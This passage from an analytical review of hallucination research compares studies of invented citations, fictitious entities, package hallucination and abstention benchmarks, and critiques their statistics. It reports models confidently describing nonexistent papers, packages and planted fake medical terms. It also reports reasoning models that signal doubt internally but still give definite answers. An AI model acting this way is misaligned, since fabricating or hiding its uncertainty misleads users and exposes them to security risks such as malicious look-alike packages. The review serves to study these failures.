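The study closest to HalluHard's questions about papers is small. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references on Google Scholar. Eighty-one referred to real papers. Niimi then used a program to score how closely the text of each of those 81 references matched the correct reference, with 1 for a perfect match.

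The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 citations to 100 is as big as the step from 100 to 1,000. The turning point on a fitted curve was at roughly 100 citations, and above about 1,000 the model's references matched the real ones almost perfectly. Niimi concludes that the model had memorised these references nearly word for word.

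Niimi also graded each reference 2 if fully correct, 1 if some details were wrong and 0 if the paper did not exist. References to papers with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and the rest averaged 0.725. Those averages fit groups of 49 and 51 references, so the comparison must include the 19 invented ones. A paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so all 19 presumably went into the low group and pulled its average down. Without them, that group's average would be about 1.16, not far below the other group's 1.245.

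The same arithmetic implies that only 12 of the 49 references to highly cited papers were correct in every detail. A reference with a wrong page number can still score close to 1 because its text is almost identical to that of the correct reference. GPT-4.1 may therefore reliably reproduce a famous paper's title and first author but still get a number wrong. A question about a DOI would expose that kind of error.

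Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, instead varied how well known the topic was. They asked GPT-4o to write literature reviews on three mental disorders: major depression, which is well known and heavily researched; binge eating disorder, which is less so; and body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. For each disorder, the model wrote one general review and one on digital treatments. The researchers then searched for all 176 references by hand.

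| | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 68 | 60 | 48 |
| Invented | 6% | 28% | 29% |
| Real, with errors | 34% | 28% | 50% |
| Fully correct | 60% | 43% | 21% |

The share of invented references jumps between depression and binge eating disorder and then stays level, which looks like a threshold. The share of fully correct references falls steadily across all three, which looks like a slope. Both come from the same 176 references, so the apparent shape depends on what counts as an error. (The paper's abstract says that 59% of the real references on body dysmorphic disorder were accurate, but the results section gives 10 of 34, or 29%, which is the figure used here.)

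HalluHard leaves open whether models get DOIs wrong however famous the subject is, and the DOI errors in this study help answer that. Among real references that included a DOI, the DOI was wrong in 27% of those on depression, 34% on binge eating disorder and 65% on body dysmorphic disorder. Wrong DOIs were the most common error overall, so models find DOIs hard in general, but they got them wrong much more often for body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three.

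Six reviews are still a very small sample, and references within one review are not independent. The results for the narrower reviews also don't fit the rarity explanation. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. If errors increased with rarity, the digital review on body dysmorphic disorder should have had the highest share of invented references of the six, but its share was 24%, compared with 46% in the digital review on binge eating disorder.

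### When the model chooses what to cite

In both of these experiments the model chose which papers to cite, so the researchers did not control how obscure the papers were. A model can cite only the few obscure papers it remembers, which would make it look better on obscure papers than it is. Invented references also have no citation count, so nobody can tell whether one was a failed attempt at a famous paper, a failed attempt at an obscure one or not an attempt at any particular paper. This makes it impossible to calculate an error rate for papers with, say, ten citations.

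A much larger audit has the same limitation. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models were small or mid-range, and none used web search. The share Naser counted as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of these "invented" references were probably real papers with wrong details. Naser's software compared each reference with three databases and required a match of at least 80 out of 100. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and another model checked 75 of these for Naser and found 71 to be genuine. If scores of 65 or more are accepted, the range for the share of invented references narrows to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

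The real references were mostly to well-known papers. Their median citation count was between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields had 50 to 100. Naser describes this as a bias towards popular papers. That is plausible, but the wording of the prompts may also explain it. They asked for the "most important and influential papers" or the "most significant recent advances", and a human expert would also cite highly cited papers in response.

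Some of Naser's prompts also supplied a list of candidate papers to choose from, and the overall figures seem to include these prompts. About 42% of references in the whole dataset were invented, compared with 74.1% for prompts requesting recent papers and 55.0% for those requesting foundational ones, so the dataset must include other prompts with a much lower rate. The candidate lists could therefore also have affected the median citation counts.

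The difference between recent and foundational papers is more informative, because every model did worse on recent ones. This fits the idea that models do better on papers that other texts mention often, but recent papers are also more likely to have been published after a model's training cut-off. The differences between fields are consistent with errors increasing as a subject becomes rarer. The hallucination rate was 26.6% in AI, whose papers are plentiful online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals.

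In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) controlled rarity by selecting 931 papers in three groups: popular, little-cited, and published in 2025 or 2026. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author and asked for a complete reference. All three models could search the web. The share of correct details, such as the year or journal, was 27.7 percentage points lower for the recent papers than for the popular ones.

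Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search, but their own check suggests another cause. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 and only 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it can't have memorised papers from either year. The researchers attribute the drop to how recently search tools had indexed the papers. The 27.7-point gap therefore reflects newness as well as obscurity. An uncited paper from 2015 may be much easier to find than one from last month.

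### Why two studies found almost no link

Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, also chose the papers themselves, but they asked about the papers' contents. They started with 293 award-winning computational linguistics papers, and annotators wrote 100 questions in each of nine languages, including English and Telugu. Sixteen open models produced more than 7,000 answers. The papers' citation counts were almost the same whether or not the answers about them were hallucinated, and the difference was not statistically significant in any language.

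The type of question mattered more. In the researchers' breakdown of 877 cases, models hallucinated on 76% of questions asking for a quantity and 71% of those asking for a missing piece of information, but only 35% of yes-or-no questions. A model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, which may explain much of this difference.

The most convincing explanation for the conflict with Niimi's result is that citations repeat a paper's title and authors, not its contents. One CAP question asks which Indian languages a particular test set covers. If a thousand papers cite the one that introduced the test set, all of them list its title and authors, but only a few may name the languages. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of how often a model has seen a detail from a paper, even though they are a good measure of how often it has seen the reference.

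The choice of papers would also have weakened any link, because all of them won awards and the dataset leaves out papers that hardly anyone notices. The prompts gave the title and first author, and some added the start of the abstract, which could help a model answer questions about papers it didn't remember. Most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion weights and may have known few details of even the famous papers.

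Sinha and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is both fluent and false, so a false answer in broken Telugu goes into the comparison group with the correct answers. This blurs the contrast most in Telugu and Gujarati, where the models often struggled to write fluently. It matters less in English, where false answers were the main problem, but the citation counts didn't differ significantly there either.

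Small model size can't explain the other negative result, because Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked the models for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue that gives each medical concept a number. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes the models gave did not exist. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it was −0.04. The tendency to invent more codes for rarer concepts is real, but rarity accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

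The codes resemble DOIs, since both are long identifiers that a model can't work out from a name, so this result is worth taking seriously. But Born and colleagues measured how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries, whereas a model needs to have seen the concept's code. Doctors may write "hypertension" constantly without its SNOMED number, so a concept that is common in hospitals could easily have a code that is rare in training text.

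The choice of statistic may also make a link between rarity and errors harder to detect. Born and colleagues appear to have used raw counts, while Niimi used logarithms. If a few concepts are thousands of times more common than the rest, a correlation based on raw counts depends mostly on those few and can be close to zero even if errors fall with every tenfold increase in frequency.

The correlation also covers only codes that don't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time, so the other 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. The analysis therefore left out about three quarters of its errors, which rarity could have affected differently. The researchers used a commercial engine to produce the frequency counts, and all but one of them list their only affiliation as Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system. This affiliation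 gives them an interest in showing that language models invent codes, but no obvious interest in whether rarity is the cause.

### HalluHard's results by programming language

HalluHard's coding questions offer indirect evidence, since Python appears in far more public code than Scala or Elixir. Fan and colleagues report the fewest hallucinations in Python "across all models" and suggest this could be further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche knowledge. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination for five of the 17 configurations.

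| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |

The summary is not quite right, because GPT-5.2 with thinking did slightly better in R than in Python, and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well in both. These exceptions don't mean much by themselves, since each model gave only 150 responses per language and GPT-5.2's two results differ by a single response.

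GPT-5's hallucination rate was 33 points higher in Elixir than in Python. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points if the responses are independent, and somewhat more in practice because three responses come from each conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was only 3 points, well within its margin of about 9.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the errors, because the models differ in which languages they handle worse. Both Claude models in the table did better in Elixir than in R, which has many more users, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in Elixir. Developers may have trained their models on different amounts of Elixir code, or given some of them more practice with it after pretraining. If so, the number of people who use a language is only a rough guide to how much of it a particular model was trained on.

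The languages differ in more than popularity. For example, if typical answers in one language need more function calls, a model has more chances to fail in that language. The coding results fit the idea that rare subjects cause more errors, but they would be weak evidence without the studies of names, cases and references.

### A slope, a threshold or a peak

Two further studies found fewer errors on the most famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped subjects by Wikipedia page views and found that 5% of models' answers were correct for the least popular group, compared with 52% for the most popular. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists. Error rates were lower in all eight model settings when at least one of the two was in the top 1% by fame. In one GPT setting, the rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%.

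| Study | Measure of rarity | Who chose the items | Result for rarer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (*WildHallucinations*) | Improbability of the name | Testers | Fewer fully correct answers |
| *Large Legal Fictions* | Court level, place in citation network | Testers | More errors |
| Niimi | Citations | Model | Less accurate references |
| Linardon and colleagues | Awareness and research on the topic | Testers chose topics, model chose papers | Fewer correct references |
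| Naser | Recent or foundational work | Mostly the model | More invented references to recent work |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Citations and date | Testers | Less accurate references to recent papers |
| Sinha and colleagues | Citations | Testers | No clear difference |
| Born and colleagues | Mentions in hospital records | Testers | Almost no difference |
| *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* | Wikipedia page views | Testers | Fewer correct answers |
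| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Page views, length and links on Wikipedia | Testers | More errors outside the top 1% |

The evidence best supports a gradual increase in errors as a subject becomes rarer, measured on a logarithmic scale, at least for references and simple facts. A gradual trend can also produce results that look like thresholds, such as the sharp improvement above the 90th percentile of Supreme Court cases. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in citations, and a case at the 50th percentile has 10 citations, one at the 90th has 100 and one at the 99th has 1,000. Accuracy then rises by 10 points between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and by another 10 between the 90th and 99th. A chart of accuracy by percentile would bend sharply at the 90th, even though there is no threshold at 100 citations.

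The levelling-off Niimi found at about 1,000 citations has a similarly ordinary explanation, since the similarity score can't go above 1 and any curve that keeps rising must eventually flatten. The figure of 1,000 also comes from one model and one field, and a larger model might reach the same level with fewer citations.

A slope of this kind doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because all of them predict it.

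For HalluHard's research questions, the distinction between errors in references and errors about contents matters more than the exact shape of the curve. Niimi's results suggest that models should make far more mistakes in references to papers with 5 to 30 citations than in references to papers with more than 1,000. The CAP results suggest that the gap could be much smaller for claims about what the papers contain, and most of the failures that Fan and colleagues found were in such claims.

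The peak in the middle that the middle-zone hypothesis predicts is harder to find in these studies. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the most relevant figures, because it separates errors that draw on real associations with the subject from errors that don't. The first kind made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. Familiarity therefore seems to produce its own type of error. But the other errors fell from 94% to 34%, so the total error rate fell by about half, from 95% to 48%.

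Correct answers and errors add up to 100% in these figures, so they include no abstentions. Niimi likewise told the model to give five references with no explanation, and Linardon's study requested at least 20. The middle-zone hypothesis predicts a peak only for models that often decline, so these studies are poor tests of it. The studies of citation counts and popularity support half of the predicted curve, where errors fall as subjects go from obscure to famous. Whether the other half holds depends on how reliably models decline questions about things that don't exist.

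## Do models decline questions about things that do not exist?

Fan and colleagues found that models tend to decline questions about invented things, and they cite an earlier benchmark, HalluLens, as consistent with this. But HalluLens's results vary widely, and in some later tests, models nearly always treated invented things as real.

### How HalluLens invents names

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up almost 10,000 names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they swapped words between real names, producing an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", for example, and checked that the results were not in their database of real names. For businesses, events and products, they had two language models generate names and a third combine them, because a model often identifies a name it made up as not real. They then searched the web to check that nothing had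 those names.

They asked 13 models to describe these things and counted any description as a hallucination. The hallucination rate, averaged over the two kinds of name, ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B. The kind of name also made a large difference. GPT-4o described 66% of the things with swapped names but only 19% of those with brainstormed names.

HalluLens also includes short questions, based on Wikipedia pages, about real subjects, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. These allow a rough version of HalluHard's comparison. The table gives the published rates for six of the models, except in the last column, which multiplies the share of real questions each model attempted by the share of those attempts that were wrong.

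| Model | Invented items described | Real questions declined | Real questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30% | 16% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 75% |

Twelve of the 13 models answered a larger share of the real questions than of the invented ones, which agrees with HalluHard. But only six hallucinated on a larger share of the real questions, and for GPT-4o the difference was one percentage point. The comparison is loose because the Wikipedia questions cover famous subjects as well as obscure ones and ask for a single fact instead of a description. Still, HalluLens gives much stronger support to HalluHard's claim about when models decline than to its claim about where they hallucinate more.

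### When the invention is a detail

The questions in HalluLens and in HalluHard's invented groups are about the invented thing itself, but a question about something else can also contain an invented detail. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted made-up details in descriptions of patients in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, published in *Communications Medicine*. One of the invented terms was "renal stormblood rebound echo", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*.

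Omar and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the planted detail. Models did this in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce these errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

These high rates don't prove that a hidden invention is harder to catch. GPT-4o's 53% is between its HalluLens rates for brainstormed and swapped names, so where the invention appears may matter less than its name.

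*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested both placements. Of its 100 questions on orthodontics, 20 were about an invented thing and 25 mentioned one as a detail, such as a fictitious type of brace listed among real ones. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gave 225 responses to these questions. At least 98 (44%) described an invented appliance or device at length without expressing any doubt. That figure combines the two placements, but it shows that well-known commercial models still accepted many inventions in mid-2026.

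*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) offers a reason why models might miss a planted detail. In one example, a model had to calculate a dollar total from a problem that gave no prices. The model replied that the total could not be determined when the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, but it multiplied and answered $42 when the added detail was that Jones sold each item for $3. The model noticed missing information but did not question an invented detail that supplied it.

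Accepting the $3 price is not clearly a mistake, since a user who writes "given that" may be supplying the price. It's harder to excuse models for claiming that a source passage contained the invented detail. If the explanation is right, HalluHard's questions should be relatively easy to decline. A question about an invented paper's DOI doesn't give the model the fact it needs, whereas a made-up test result gives it something to interpret.

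### Questions that take existence for granted

A model can respond very differently to "Does this exist?" and "When did this begin?" For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

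The table shows how often five of the 23 models treated an invented term as real, for each type of question.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

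Gemini 3.6 Flash classified only 6% of the terms as real, yet it gave meanings for 42% of the terms. It also did slightly worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on every type of question.

Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for only 1% of terms but said 14% existed when asked directly, so a question's presumption that the term exists is not the whole explanation. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places limit what counts as an answer, while a question about meaning allows many plausible replies. The same could apply to HalluHard, whose templates ask for details such as a year or a DOI. Models may have declined these questions more often than they would have declined to say what an invented paper was about.

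A model can also hallucinate while declining to answer. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information about related subjects in 11 of them. For example, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that there was no well-documented event of that name, then described an unrelated incident that never happened.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) used false claims instead of invented names and varied how strongly each question presumed the claim was true, on a five-step scale. With low reasoning, gpt-oss-20b responded accurately to 78% of the false claims at the weakest level of presumption and 26% at the strongest. Reasoning made Qwen 3 8B harder to mislead, as its accuracy fell from 80% to 55% with thinking and from 75% to 37% without it.

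The tone of a request also affects how often models hallucinate. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that could not be carried out as written, many because they named software that doesn't exist. Models hallucinated on 64% of the requests that asked for an example for a company's internal documentation, and on 43% of those from someone learning the language. The researchers wrote each request in only one style, so some of this gap could come from other differences between the requests. Their margin of error, which allows for this, puts the gap between 8 and 34 points.

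### Names that sound real

Dasu and colleagues found that, across the 17 models, 94% of responses accepted an invented npm package (npm is the main library of reusable JavaScript code). When the request misspelled the name of a real package, only 14% of responses used the wrong name. A misspelling is easier to handle because it has an obvious correction, and it also looks wrong, unlike a well-formed invented name.

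One request said that the user was on a deadline and needed the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite" to load settings from a file. The package doesn't exist, but 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2, which HalluHard also tested, supplied an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip. It treated the package as real in all 22 requests that named a made-up JavaScript or Rust package. Such answers are a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models have treated as real.

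The rate varied with the programming language, from 94% for JavaScript packages to 63% for Python and 33% for Java. Perhaps JavaScript has so many small packages named with common words that an unfamiliar name looks plausible. Larger models hallucinated less, but the improvement depended on the type of request. Hallucinations fell from 84% in the group of smallest models to 32% in the group of largest models on requests that were impossible in theory, such as breaking a known mathematical limit. They fell only from 88% to 61% on requests that named plausible software, protocols or features that don't exist. This may be because models can learn mathematical limits from textbooks but have no similar source for which packages don't exist.

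HalluLens found a similar pattern. GPT-4o mistook its swapped names, made entirely of words from real names, for real ones more than three times as often as it did the brainstormed names. Both results strengthen the suspicion that HalluHard's models declined some invented titles because they sounded made up. This is less of a concern with PhantomBench, because human raters found its invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones.

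### Training a model to decline, or not to

Post-training probably accounts for much of the gap between Llama and Mistral in HalluLens, as Bang and colleagues suggest. It can give a model a default refusal, like the one Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not every model has one. Later training can also weaken a model's tendency to decline.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some contained false premises, but many left out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is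 to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had an internal signal that a problem was unsolvable but did not say so.

The effect depends on the type of training. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention generally improved with training on example answers and human preferences, then got worse with training that rewarded correct answers on tasks where answers could be checked.

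Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) changed the rewards used in training in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Ordinary training on maths problems rewarded "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, which is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. Although the new training problems were all mathematical, the model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell slightly, from 90% to 85% on one set of school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of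 competition problems.

This is stronger evidence for the incentive argument than Naboulsi's comparison of released models, because Song and colleagues started from the same model and changed the training problems and what earned a reward. However, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, which most users do not do. One of the four models, a small one specialised in maths, barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and learned to decline only when the share was raised to 30%.

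Developers' 2026 models still differ widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.1, rejected only 43%, and Arena concludes that developers can train this skill. The questions don't test invented names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but a modest bias in judging could not explain gaps this large.

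Small models differ just as much. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for about 26% and 13% of the same questions.

### Declining questions about real things

A model that declined every question would never accept an invented item, so refusals are informative only if the model declines invented items more often than real ones. The difference between the two refusal rates measures this. In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B declined 87% of the invented items and 83% of the Wikipedia questions, a difference of 4 points. GPT-4o declined 58% and 4%, a difference of 54 points. GPT-4o accepted about three times as many invented items as Llama, but it was much better at telling when to decline.

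For Claude 3 Haiku, the difference was −3 points. These figures may understate how well the models distinguish real subjects from invented ones, since a model can identify a subject as real and still decline because it lacks the requested fact. But PhantomBench found a similar pattern. The three models that most often declined questions about invented items, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common real ones.

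Two other tests found almost no wrongful refusals. Dasu and colleagues counted one in 1,547 responses to feasible programming requests, and the on-device model declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. These results are weak evidence about obscure things, however. Dasu and colleagues typically made a request feasible by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job, and such packages are likely to be well known. Real packages with very few users would have been a harder test. Song and colleagues checked for harm from their training only on maths, so the model that declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might also have declined many ordinary ones.

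A model that declines questions about unfamiliar names will also decline questions about real events and papers from after its training cut-off. If it declines 90% of questions about invented titles purely because they are unfamiliar, it should decline about 90% of questions about new papers with equally plausible titles. "I can't verify this paper" would be a reasonable response in both cases, but "this paper does not exist" would be false for the new papers.

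Researchers can also mistake real things for nonexistent ones. The documents that Jung and Gonen searched end in 2023, and a later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of their invented items as existing. Removing those items did not change the findings.

Models have a much easier task when they are given the relevant evidence. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) described small grid-based worlds to models and asked some questions that the description could not settle. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 0.1% of these questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.4%. A model answering from its weights has no such description to check, so it has to judge from familiarity whether something exists.

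### Are rare and invented things treated alike?

Jung and Gonen also compared invented items with rare real ones, which appeared no more than 15 times in their document collection. They measured how often models declined to answer in 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item. The rates of declining for rare and invented items had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common and invented items. Models also declined in similar ways for rare and invented items, for example by expressing uncertainty or guessing that the user had made a typing error. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented items can stand in for rare ones in tests.

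The PhantomBench correlation is compatible with HalluHard's finding that models treat rare and invented items differently, because a correlation shows only that two rates rise and fall together. If three models declined 30%, 50% and 70% of questions about rare items, and 50%, 70% and 90% of those about invented ones, the correlation would be perfect even though every model declined the invented items 20 points more often. The PhantomBench result suggests that whatever makes a model more likely to decline questions about invented things also makes it more likely to decline questions about rare ones. That fits Brzezinka's finding that obscure names look almost as unfamiliar inside a model as invented names do.

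Language models therefore do not consistently decline requests involving invented items. In the programming test, differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 15%. HalluHard's questions presume that the invented paper or artwork exists, which makes them harder to decline. In other respects they are easier to decline, because they ask directly about the invented item, the templates mostly ask for exact details, and at least some of the titles sound made up. The low hallucination rate that the middle-zone hypothesis predicts for unfamiliar things occurs for some models and questions, but not when a programmer asks for a plausible JavaScript package that does not exist.

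## Do newer models and web search solve the problem?

The models in HalluHard's February 2026 paper are now about a year old, and most of them answered without searching the web. Developers have released much stronger models since, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Some of the newest models rarely give wrong answers on short factual questions, and search removes most invented references. Both changes help less when a model cites a real source for a claim the source doesn't support.

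### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test in November 2025 that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) criticises most benchmarks for rewarding guessing, as Kalai and colleagues do. The first version of the test had 6,000 questions in six areas, including health, law and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

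The test's main score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer doesn't change the score, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. This version is also harder, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Models don't seem to have memorised the published questions, since the 86 models tested at that point scored almost the same on public and private ones.

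The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports Carbon's rate as 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly.

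If Carbon answered exactly 45 of 100 questions correctly, the rate would apply to the other 55. Since 4.2% of 55 is 2.3, it would get two or three wrong and decline or only partly answer about 53. Carbon may well have answered more than 45 correctly, because 45% is just the minimum for inclusion in the comparison, and it would then have made even fewer errors.

The minimum is needed because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. The next-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably stores far less knowledge than Google's.

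Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but a much higher hallucination rate. Its score of 67 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must have answered about 12% of questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45 are correct | 45 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 4.2% |
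| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, Fable's true rate could be between 51% and 63%. In this comparison, Fable would give 34 more correct answers than Carbon and about 10 more wrong ones. Some users would prefer that, but someone who saw only the hallucination rates would think Fable was far less reliable than it is.

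A developer can lower this rate quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* reported that, on the earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. If the older model had answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, it would have got 46 wrong, and the newer one would have got 54 right and about 23 wrong.

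In that example, the newer model makes about 22 fewer errors but gives only four more correct answers. Most of the improvement comes from declining to answer, or answering partially, where the older model would have been wrong. This fits the view that guessing is largely a habit from training. It also means a falling hallucination rate doesn't show that models have learned more about obscure subjects.

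Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by subject area and programming language, but not by how rare the facts are, so the results don't show whether the remaining errors are mostly about obscure subjects or spread evenly.

### Why HalluHard gives much higher rates

In later HalluHard results, GPT-5.4 with thinking had a hallucination rate of 46.8% without web search. The original paper by Fan and colleagues reported averages of 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with thinking, so OpenAI's models have improved steadily on the test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a rate of 74.8% without search in the later results, only about 2 points better than the original average of 77.1% for GLM-4.7.

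These models are different from the ones at the top of AA-Omniscience, so progress could explain some of the contrast. It can't explain all of it, because the same model can get very different rates on different tests. Voss cites a rate of 7% for GPT-5.4 on a summarising test run by the company Vectara. That test gives the model the source text, while HalluHard without search requires it to recall both the facts and their sources.

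The two benchmarks also treat declining differently. If a model declines 80 of 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, gets 10 right and gets 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 90 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 11%. If it declines as many on HalluHard and half of the claims in its other 20 responses fail, its rate is 50%, because declined questions add no claims and so don't lower the rate.

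The benchmarks also differ in how much each answer has to get right. AA-Omniscience questions call for a single fact, while HalluHard requires an explanation with sources, then answers to two follow-up questions. A model might correctly answer a short question about whether a drug lowers blood pressure. In a longer answer, it might add a dose and the number of patients in a trial, and cite a real trial that used a different dose. The judge would fail the claim about the dose even if the drug does work at the stated dose.

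Commercial AI products can also give answers that are more reliable than their citations. Voss describes an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms made errors in their citations more often than in their answers.

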